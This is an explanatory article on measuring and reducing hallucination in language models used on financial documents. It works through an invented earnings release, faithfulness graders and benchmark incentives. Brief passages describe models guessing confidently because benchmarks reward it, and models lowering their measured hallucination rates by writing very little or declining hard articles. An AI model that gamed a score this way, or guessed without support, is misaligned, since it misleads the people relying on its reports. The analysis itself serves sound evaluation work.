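# Controlling Hallucination in Language Models for Finance and Other Accuracy-Sensitive Work

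## What unfaithful generation is and why finance is exposed to it

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes answers, summaries and other prose on request. Banks, investment firms and corporate finance departments use these models to summarise company filings, answer questions about earnings calls and draft documents for clients. The prose is usually fluent, but some of it contains statements that the documents do not support, such as a figure that is not in the filing or a growth rate that belongs to a different division. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. The term also covers false statements, whether or not the model was given a document.

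A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the instructions, any documents supplied and the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it and repeats the calculation. When a model summarizes a filing, a revenue figure in the filing makes the same digits much more probable in the summary. But patterns from training also shape the probabilities, and no step compares the finished sentence with the filing, so the model can assign a high probability to a summary that contradicts it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that word-by-word training does not necessarily reward a model for keeping to its source.

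Older language models often produced nonsense, which readers spotted at once. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that current models' errors are harder to detect because the surrounding text is so fluent.

### Definitions

A model's output is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. A careful reader can check faithfulness using only the source document, but checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, and people sometimes dispute that authority.

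The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination come from research on summarisation. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if any span of it was unsupported by the document. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the document, while extrinsic ones add material that is not there. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Those rates describe the models of 2020 and are a poor guide to current ones. Most people now use the definitions in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it.

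### A worked example

The following passage imitates an earnings release, the announcement in which a company publishes its quarterly results. The company and its figures are invented.

> Tarnbrook Instruments reported revenue of $412.6 million for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on March 31, 2026. Revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $397.1 million, restated from $401.3 million. Sensors revenue rose 9% to $251.0 million, and Controls revenue fell 3% to $161.6 million. Order backlog fell 4% to $530 million. Operating income was $49.5 million, down from $52.4 million. Adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring costs of $8.3 million, was $57.8 million. The company closed its Leeds plant in February.

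A model might summarise it like this:

> Tarnbrook Instruments reported revenue of $421.6 million for the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Controls revenue was $251.0 million. Order backlog rose 4%. Restructuring costs were $8.3 billion, a result of the Leeds plant closure. Adjusted operating income was $57.8 million.

The summary is fluent, and it has seven faults.

| Error | Release | Summary | Relation to the source |
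|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Revenue of $412.6 million | $421.6 million | Contradicts it |
| Wrong period | Third quarter of fiscal 2026 | First quarter of fiscal 2026 | Contradicts it |
| Wrong unit | Costs of $8.3 million | $8.3 billion | Contradicts it |
| Swapped entity | $251.0 million belongs to Sensors | $251.0 million belongs to Controls | Contradicts it |
| Reversed direction | Backlog fell 4% | Backlog rose 4% | Contradicts it |
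| Invented cause | Closure and costs appear separately | The closure caused the costs | Adds to it |
| Misleading omission | Operating income fell to $49.5 million | Only the adjusted figure appears | Supported but incomplete |

The first six are hallucinations because each adds a statement to the summary that the release doesn't support. The wrong period is an easy mistake to make, because January to March is the first quarter of the calendar year but the third quarter of Tarnbrook's financial year. The invented cause is the most tempting, because an accountant would probably guess that closing a plant produced the restructuring costs. The guess might be right, but nothing in the release connects the two.

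The omission is a different kind of error. The summary correctly reports adjusted operating income of $57.8 million, but a reader who sees only that sentence will miss the fall in operating income, which may be the most important news in the release. A check that looks only for unsupported statements will not catch the omission. If the summary had also dropped the word "adjusted", the sentence would have been a hallucination, because the release gives a different figure for operating income.

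Researchers differ on which errors count as hallucinations. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY sort faults in financial summaries into ten types of hallucination. Their list includes entity swaps, numerical errors, confused dates, invented causes and dropped qualifiers, so all six of Tarnbrook's unsupported statements would count. *FinSAgent* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), puts figures from the wrong fiscal period and confusions of unit in a separate group of finance-specific errors. The same summary would therefore get a lower hallucination count under *FinSAgent*'s scheme.

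The definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" also vary between papers. Under the 2022 survey's wording, the invented cause is extrinsic because the release neither confirms nor refutes it. Under the definition of Maynez and colleagues, it is arguably intrinsic because the closure and the costs are both in the release and the summary misrepresents how they relate. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and calls every departure from a supplied document intrinsic, including additions. It is safer to ask of each statement whether the source supports it, contradicts it or does not address it.

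### Faithful but false, unfaithful but true

Suppose Tarnbrook's books show revenue of $402.6 million, but someone at the company mistyped it as $412.6 million in the release. A summary that gives revenue as $412.6 million is then faithful to the release but false, and checking it against the release cannot reveal the mistake.

Suppose a summary includes the sentence "The Leeds plant employed 240 people." The sentence happens to be true, but it is unfaithful because the release has no headcount. The model reproduced the number from a news article in its training data.

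Models do this even when told not to. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers gave models deliberately altered facts and told them to use only those facts and to preserve every value exactly. One input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the actual year. The finance equivalent would be a model that replaces a restated figure with the one from its training data.

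Specialists disagree about whether a false statement made without a source document counts as a hallucination. Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, recognise two kinds of hallucination, one against the facts and one against the source. Bang and colleagues object to the first. In their example, a model with training data up to September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By 2024 that is wrong, but it agrees with everything in the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. In another example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. That answer is true, but they count it as a hallucination. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when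 it is uncertain avoids hallucinating but knows no more than before, while giving it up-to-date documents can make its answers more factual. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) states that the choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures", so a good score on questions about remembered facts is weak evidence that a model will summarise filings faithfully.

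Maynez and colleagues made a case for tolerating true additions. They argued that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and they were willing to accept hallucinations that improved a summary and were factually correct.

An auditor has good reasons to refuse. Much of an audit consists of tracing figures to documents, and the figure of 240 employees can't be traced to one. Remembered and invented facts look the same on the page, so the reviewer must either research both or trust both. Remembered facts also go out of date; the headcount may have halved between the news article and the closure. In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built a system for checking answers about filings. When the system finds no evidence for a claim, it marks the claim unverifiable and searches again. They argue that accepting the claim by default would treat missing evidence as supporting evidence,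 which regulatory work does not allow. The stricter rule seems better for summaries of filings, and it adds little work for the analyst because anyone who needs the headcount can supply a document that contains it.

### What makes financial text hard

Tarnbrook's seven-sentence release contains ten dollar amounts and three percentages. Most of the amounts are plausible answers to more than one question. A model that picks the wrong one still produces a sensible-looking sentence with a real figure from the document.

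When a company restates a figure, there are two correct-looking values for the same quantity. Tarnbrook's revenue grew 3.9% against the restated $397.1 million, but 2.8% against the original $401.3 million. Last year's release contains only the original figure and doesn't show that the company later replaced it, so a model working from both releases has to identify which one takes precedence.

The choice between reported and adjusted measures has a similar effect. Tarnbrook's operating margin is 12.0% reported and 14.0% adjusted. Companies choose for themselves what to exclude from adjusted figures, so two companies' adjusted margins may not be comparable even when both are correct.

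Many companies also divide the same revenue several ways, by product line, region and type of customer. Sales of sensors in Europe would be included in both the Sensors total and the European total, so adding the two would count them twice. Fiscal years complicate comparisons because a rival that reports by calendar year would label the same three months as its first quarter. Units change within a single filing, with tables often in thousands and the commentary in millions. *FinSAgent* lists confusing percentages with basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) among its numerical errors.

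Pawar and colleagues used difficulties of this sort to build a test set. They had a language model write fictional financial texts of about 500 words, each with features meant to provoke one type of error. For entity swaps, a text had to name at least three similar entities, such as three banks, and interleave their figures. For numerical errors, it needed at least eight to ten specific numbers, some of them close together, such as 3.2% and 3.7%. Other texts buried negations in subordinate clauses, told events out of order, or set two related events side by side without stating that one caused the other. These features reflect what people at a bank expect to cause errors, not measurements of how often each one does.

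When a question spans several periods or companies, a model may also assert trends or comparisons without sufficient evidence. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on SEC filings, labels these two errors separately. Systems that search the filings before they answer also hallucinate. *FinSAgent* classified the wrong answers of several such systems and found that hallucination was the most common type of error in all of them.

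The same features also cause errors in the software that checks summaries. In Guo and colleagues' system, 52% of false alarms involved hedged wording such as "approximately" or "roughly", and 31% involved restated figures.

### Errors that have reached readers

In the best-documented recent case, KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, withdrew a long report on AI agents after GPTZero, an AI-detection company, found fabrications and mangled citations in it (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). A single case shows that such errors can pass a large firm's review, but not how often they do.

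Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reports a survey in which 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or an external audience.

A higher figure comes from a survey that Macabacus, which sells software for creating and checking financial models and documents, published of its own users in September 2026. According to Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, 62% believe that an AI-generated error reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, and 46% of those chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". The headline of the press release, Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), overstates this as 62% saying that such an error reached a client. The press release mentions 75,000 users but not how many of them replied. The survey is decent evidence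 that finance professionals distrust their own review process, but it is not a reliable measure of how often errors get through.

Another vendor's figure from the same month measures something different. Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advice firms, put 121 consumer questions about pensions, tax, debt and similar matters to 18 models, five times each. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports that the models made mistakes 57% of the time. According to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and the 57% is an average over the 17 models still in service. The best of them passed 61% of the time.

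This test measures whether advice is correct and complete, not whether it is faithful, because the markers checked each answer against a list of required points rather than a document the model was meant to follow. Incomplete answers and missing figures, limits or deadlines made up more than half of the failures. Fabricated rules, the category closest to hallucination, accounted for 6.1% of failures, or roughly 3.5% of all answers.

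## How unfaithfulness is measured

To measure faithfulness, a grader, either a person or another model, compares a model's text with the document the model worked from. In the full procedure, the grader splits the text into atomic claims, finds the part of the source that bears on each claim, decides whether the source supports it, and combines the verdicts into a score. Many graders skip the splitting and judge a whole summary at once.

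### From text to verdicts

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible fact that a checker can verify without the surrounding text. The sentence "Restructuring costs were $8.3 billion, a result of the Leeds plant closure" from the Tarnbrook summary contains three claims: the costs were $8.3 billion, the Leeds plant closed, and the closure caused the costs. The release contradicts the first claim, supports the second and does not address the third. Split this way, the whole summary has eight claims, six of them unsupported.

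The error count depends on how the splitter handles context. "Adjusted operating income was $57.8 million" is supported as it stands, but its meaning depends on context, because the summary has already placed all its figures in the first quarter. If the splitter adds the period to every claim, this one becomes false too. If the wrong quarter were the summary's only fault, there would be one error when the period is stated once, but an error in each of the five figures when it is added to every claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the same trade-off in fact-checking, where very small claims lose the context a checker needs, so neither extreme is ideal. It tests several remedies, including checking each small claim a second time with the full original statement in view.

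A language model usually splits the text into claims, and it can make mistakes. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that with one method, the original text supported only 86% of the extracted claims. It also found that FActScore, a common measure of the share of claims that are supported, changed with the splitting method. It recommends discarding any extracted claim that the original text does not support. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds a test of whether the claims together cover everything in the original, since any claim the splitter drops goes unchecked.

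Finding the relevant passage is easy with Tarnbrook's seven sentences. With a 200-page annual report, software has to search for the passage, and if it retrieves the wrong table, a correct claim will look unsupported.

Graders judge a claim by whether the source passage entails it, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. This standard is stricter than plausibility but doesn't require matching words. For example, "Revenue grew 3.9%" appears nowhere in Tarnbrook's release, but it follows from the two revenue figures, so a grader who can't do the division may wrongly reject it. Many tests merge "contradicts" and "does not address" into one "unsupported" label, so their results don't distinguish a misread figure from an invented one.

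### Why the denominator matters

The same verdicts produce two different rates. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are unsupported, and the response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one unsupported claim. If each claim fails independently with probability p, the probability that a text of n claims contains an error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unfaithful, a response with 40 claims has a 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim. So someone could accurately describe the same model as hallucinating 1% of the time per claim or 33% per response. With only 10 claims per response, the response-level rate would be 9.6%. A terse model can therefore look more than three times as faithful as a wordy one that is equally accurate on each claim.

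Real errors are not independent, because a model that reads from the wrong column will get several figures wrong together, and some documents are harder than others. On the public hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells document search and question-answering software, hallucination rates are consistently higher on complex articles than on simple ones.

If 100 summaries of 40 claims each contain 40 unsupported claims in total, the claim-level rate is 1%. The response-level rate, which is the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, depends on how the errors are distributed. It would be about 33% if the errors were independent, at most 10% if they came in groups of four within a summary, and 40% if no two fell in the same summary. Neither rate can be worked out from the other, so a study should report both. The response-level rate is more useful to a bank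 deciding whether it can send summaries out unread, while the claim-level rate gives a better idea of how much correcting a reviewer will have to do.

### Human annotators

Researchers test every other grader against human labels, but people miss errors too. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked unsupported passages in summaries by ten models. A tool highlighted the source sentences closest in meaning to whatever they selected. Two or three annotators read each summary alone, then discussed their disagreements.

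The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion, it reached 0.749 for the clear cases, where a summary was either consistent with its source or contained an "unwanted" hallucination. It was 0.582 when the grading included "questionable" as a third class. The annotators also had a "benign" label for additions that are missing from the source but supported by world knowledge, such as a correct headcount for the Leeds plant.

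How a study treats these grey areas can change its conclusions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third-best of the ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, but came seventh when they also counted benign and questionable ones.

Annotators who give one verdict on a whole summary seem to pass summaries that are mostly right, even though under the strict rule one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias*. They had five open-weight models judge every sentence in four existing datasets, then compared the human verdicts with two predictions, one that failed a summary for any unsupported sentence and one that averaged the sentence scores. On two datasets the average matched the human verdicts better for all five models, and on the other two it did so for three of the five.

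That result could partly reflect mistakes by the models, so Zhang and colleagues also had an annotator re-read 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed. Of these, 61 were unsupported. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports a similar result. When two people re-examined cases in which language models disagreed with a dataset's published label, they chose "hallucination" 83% of the time in one dataset and 73% in another. A hurried reader is likely to pass a summary of an earnings call that has 39 correct claims and one wrong one.

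### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier here is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to decide whether a source supports a text. The best known is Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model). It takes a source and a response and returns a score between 0 (no support) and 1 (full support). Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated, and a language model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that fall below that threshold.

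The downloadable version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has about 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and builds on T5, an older Google language model. It has two outputs, one for "hallucinated" and one for "consistent". In one of Vectara's examples, Mark Wahlberg is a fan of Manny in the source, but Manny is a fan of Mark Wahlberg in the response. The response scores only 0.05, even though the words are the same. The main attraction is speed. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card to run a check that took a GPT-4-based tool up to 35 seconds.

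The open version of HHEM misses many hallucinations. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares it with HHEM-2.3, the version the company sells, on summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses with hallucinations marked by people. Whatever the length of the source, the open version caught at most 38% of the hallucinated summaries, while the commercial one caught at least 76%. On a set of dialogue summaries, the open version's catch rate fell from 53% to 33% once the source passed 4,608 characters, or a couple of pages. Company filings are far longer. HHEM also returns one score for the whole text, so a low score does not identify the faulty sentence unless someone splits the text first.

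### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training and can explain its verdicts, but some judges are much stricter than others. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five judges grade 200 answers from each of two small models in a test of a dental hygiene coach. For one model, one judge marked 3.5% of the answers as hallucinated, while another marked 21.5% of the same answers. All five judges flagged the other model more often, but the difference was statistically significant for only one judge.

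Newer judges are not necessarily better than older ones. *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for discussing the environmental effects of data centres, compared GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-6 Astra with human raters on 185 claims. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of the claims, GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.5%, and the human raters flagged 9.5%. GPT-4o agreed with the humans on 90.0% of verdicts, slightly more than the humans agreed with each other, but a judge that approved every claim would have agreed with them on 90.5%. When errors are rare, raw agreement is almost no evidence of whether a judge can find them.

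Some model judges tend to raise false alarms. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's judgments with human labels on a test of factuality, not faithfulness. The model accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the right ones, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. A judge like this may also reject accurate financial prose when it is cautiously worded.

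A judge can also change without notice when its developer updates it. Vectara repeated published tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, using the same prompt, and found that the balance between missed errors and false alarms had nearly reversed. Vectara, which was promoting a rival product, suspected model updates but did not prove that they were the cause.

Researchers have not settled whether a grader should split the text before checking it. Bao and colleagues found that two tools that break a summary into parts beat the strongest classifiers and whole-summary judges in their test, though they beat the best judge only narrowly. Some of the same researchers later ran tests on a wider range of datasets and found that large models usually did best when they read the summary whole.

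### How grader error distorts a low rate

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations it flags, and specificity is the share of faithful text it correctly passes. If the true hallucination rate is p, the grader reports:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 3% of claims are hallucinated, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It correctly flags 2.7% of all claims, but it also flags 5% of the 97% that are faithful, which adds 4.85%. The reported rate is about 7.6%, two and a half times the true rate, and almost two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. The grader would report a rate of 5% even for a model that never hallucinated.

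When hallucinations are common, this grader instead understates their rate, because missed errors outnumber false alarms. The two are equal when the true rate is one-third, and below that the grader overstates the rate.

If two models have true rates of 3% and 5%, the grader reports 7.6% and 9.3%. The order is right, but the gap looks less important than it is. Even the order is reliable only if the grader has the same error rates on both models. If the less faithful model stays closer to the source's wording, for example, it might trigger fewer false alarms. If this raised the grader's specificity on its text to 0.97, its reported rate would drop to about 7.4%, below the better model's 7.6%. A larger test set wouldn't help, because it reduces random variation but doesn't correct the grader's errors. Differences of a few points on a leaderboard are therefore weak grounds for choosing a model,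 unless someone has measured the grader's accuracy on each model separately.

It is possible to correct for known grader error by running the formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. People label a calibration sample, the judge grades the same sample, and comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The method also produces a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

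The correction requires many hand-labelled claims. In the example above, 200 hand-checked faithful claims would leave a margin of roughly 3.4 percentage points on either side of the corrected 3%, using the variance formula that Lee and colleagues give. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,400. Weak graders need far more, because the variance grows rapidly as sensitivity and specificity fall towards chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report judge scores without a correction or a confidence interval.

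### FaithJudge

A better grader would reduce the need for correction. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) built one called FaithJudge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It uses an LLM to grade a new summary of an article, with examples of how people graded other summaries of the same article. The prompt includes those summaries, the passages that annotators marked as hallucinated, the related parts of the source and the labels.

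The pool of examples comes from FaithBench, which has 75 articles with ten annotated summaries each, and from RAGTruth. The RAGTruth examples are summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data, with up to 150 sources for each task.

To test the method, the researchers gave the judge nine annotated summaries of a FaithBench article and had it grade the tenth. They excluded the benign and questionable cases. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing scores 50%.

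| Grader | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, best plain prompt | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, best plain prompt | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge with GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | 84.0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM and GPT-4o. Bao and colleagues chose the FaithBench articles because a group of detectors, including these two, often disagreed about the summaries. On RAGTruth's summaries, which were not selected for disagreement, the annotated examples produced a much smaller gain, raising o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 80.3% to 84.9%.

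FaithJudge still makes many mistakes. With o3-mini, it caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent summaries, for a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. Tamber and colleagues observe that it tends to flag too few summaries. With these error rates, a grader underestimates the hallucination rate when the true rate is above about 42%, and roughly two-thirds of the summaries in this test were hallucinated. On a model with a true rate of 3%, the same grader would report about 15%. Its specificity is probably higher on ordinary summaries than on FaithBench's hard cases, but it would have to be much higher for a low reported rate to be reliable.

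FaithJudge changed the rankings considerably, bringing them closer to those of human annotators. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the annotators when all types of hallucination counted, while Vectara's HHEM-based leaderboard ordered 16 differently. Vectara has since moved its leaderboard to the commercial HHEM and a new set of more than 7,700 articles, so the figure of 16 does not describe the current version. FaithJudge's own leaderboard should not be used for fine distinctions either, because in the rankings published with the paper, six responses out of 511 separated the models in sixth and tenth place.

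Its biggest limitation for a bank is that it works only on sources for which people have already annotated several summaries. A bank can use it to compare models on a fixed set of articles, but not to check a summary of a new filing.

The kind of error it catches is still relevant to finance. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, a news article described a chemical as "reportedly carcinogenic" and mentioned "no reports" of casualties in an earlier explosion. The summary dropped "reportedly" and changed "no reports" of casualties to "no casualties". A summary that changes "management expects margins to recover" to "margins will recover" makes the same mistake.

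### What the scores leave out

A faithfulness score covers only what the model wrote. It does not reflect omissions, such as leaving out the fall in Tarnbrook's operating income, or misleading emphasis. A summary could give an investor the wrong impression of the quarter by spending four sentences on rising Sensors revenue and half a sentence on the shrinking backlog, even if every claim were supported.

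Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid all hallucination by copying the article. A model can do almost as well by writing very little, particularly when the score is a response-level rate. Vectara limits copying by telling models to keep summaries under 20% of the original's length, and it publishes each model's average summary length. Neither the limit nor the average length shows whether a summary included the important points. Checking this requires a separate test in which people list what a good summary of each document must contain, much as Saturn's markers did for financial advice.

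Refusing to answer can also improve a score. Suppose a model hallucinates in 3% of its summaries of easy articles and 15% of its summaries of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its hallucination rate is 9%. If it declines to summarise half of the hard articles and the test ignores refusals, the rate falls to 7%, though the model is no more accurate on either kind of article. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate but publishes an answer rate beside it, which in this case would be 75%. FaithJudge's leaderboard is harsher and counts a response as hallucinated if it fails to summarise the article meaningfully.

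## Why models depart from a source, and what training and decoding can change

Researchers have proposed three main causes for the errors these scores measure: training and testing reward guessing, facts learned in training compete with the supplied document, and models overlook material in the middle of long inputs. A remedy for one cause may have no effect on the others.

### Rewards for guessing

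*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of the reward for guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Their argument has six steps.

1. Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to the patterns of a huge body of text. Suppose, generously, that the text contains no errors.
2. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also sort them, by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold and an error if it is not.
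3. Writing only valid statements is harder than sorting them. A model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes, on a test that mixes valid statements and random plausible errors in equal parts.
4. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a pretrained model will make mistakes on birthdays that its training text did not cover.
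5. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that answer zero, the same as a wrong one. A guess has some chance of scoring, so it always has the higher expected score.
6. Developers select and tune models by their benchmark scores, so guessing persists.

The third step is a theorem:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the model's rate of false output, and err_iiv is its rate of mistakes on the sorting test ("is it valid?"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. Their ratio is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because when δ is large, just rescaling the model's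 probabilities would reduce the training loss. If a model can sort a set of birthdays no better than chance, err_iiv is 0.5 and nearly every birthday it states will be wrong.

A second theorem links errors to facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, because many one-off facts in a sample imply many more that the sample missed. Consistent with this, models rarely get capital cities wrong, since capitals appear very often. Models do often invent references to books and articles, even though these also tend to appear more than once. The researchers suggest that these errors have a different cause, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

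The evidence for the last two steps is more direct. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) then tested a simple safeguard in the revised version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, and the software withheld the answer if the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. The rates of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

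| Model | Correct, without and with safeguard | Wrong, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a change that removed two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers. The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can withhold answers that aren't worth the risk.

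The argument's lower bounds apply to calibrated, pretrained models, so they do not prove that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know". The argument also does not establish how much hallucination comes from the scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the analysis names two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but does not separate them empirically.

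It also leaves open what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala treated a statement as a fact if it belonged to the body of documents behind the training data. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, including every accurate sentence about a new earnings release. The 2025 version takes a set of valid outputs as given and adds prompts to the framework.

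For summaries of filings, the larger gap is between factuality and faithfulness. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, defines hallucinations as confident answers that are not true. The main theorem covers any prompt, including one that contains a document, but the birthday result is about facts that a model has to remember. Tarnbrook's revenue is in the release, and the model only has to copy it. The argument is most useful for questions that the document cannot answer, such as what caused the restructuring costs. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

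Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, blame hallucination on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and reject the emphasis on incentives. In their view, a transformer represents only how words occur together, must always continue the text, and has no internal signal that it lacks the facts. If so, better scoring could reduce the number of guesses without removing their cause. As evidence, they present a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each answer against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. It blocked every false answer in their experiments.

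That result does not settle the question, because a checker that has the right answers will stop errors whatever their cause. The *Nature* experiment is also hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no usable signal of uncertainty, since the models abstained more often when the instructions required more confidence. But the signal was weak. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three points or more, all four models scored worse without the safeguard than they would have by never answering. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue well for external checks, but their argument for dismissing incentives is poor.

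### Remembered facts against the supplied text

A model can favor facts and associations from its training over the text it is given, as when Llama 4 Scout replaced the supplied date of a battle with the real one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors come from ignorance. Each of its 2,925 questions gave a description that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In many cases the model answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact separately, so it had the knowledge but failed to apply it.

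A second set of 500 questions covered everyday choices with a tempting wrong option. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise walking because short distances and walking appear together in training text, but the car has to be there to be washed. The Gemini model answered 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

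Hu and colleagues also present a theorem in which the model favors a common association over the answer that the prompt supports. The theorem assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion, so the error rates are better evidence.

In finance, the competing facts are figures that the model remembers about real companies. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate those memories are. They asked models for 197,011 annual revenue figures from 17,621 companies listed in the United States, covering 1980 to 2022. Each request was one plain sentence with no document attached. They counted an answer as a success if it was less than 10% from the true figure and as a hallucination if it was further off, with a separate category for responses that gave no number.

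Accuracy depended heavily on the year in question. Meta's Llama 3 70B gave the right revenue for 54.2% of companies in 2017 but only 6.3% in 1995, although US filings from both years are public. All four models in the full test did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. Hallucinations also made up a larger share of failures on questions about recent years. When Llama 3 70B failed to give a correct recent figure, it was more likely to give a wrong number than none.

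Company size had a similar effect. For a company with ten times the market value, the odds of a correct answer were 2.7 times as high with Llama 3 70B and 2.5 times as high with GPT-4o. The odds of a hallucination also rose, by about 21% with Llama 3 70B and 10% with GPT-4o. Both could rise because the models gave a number more often for large companies. A smaller sample with GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced similar results. All of these models are now old, so the pattern is more informative than the percentages.

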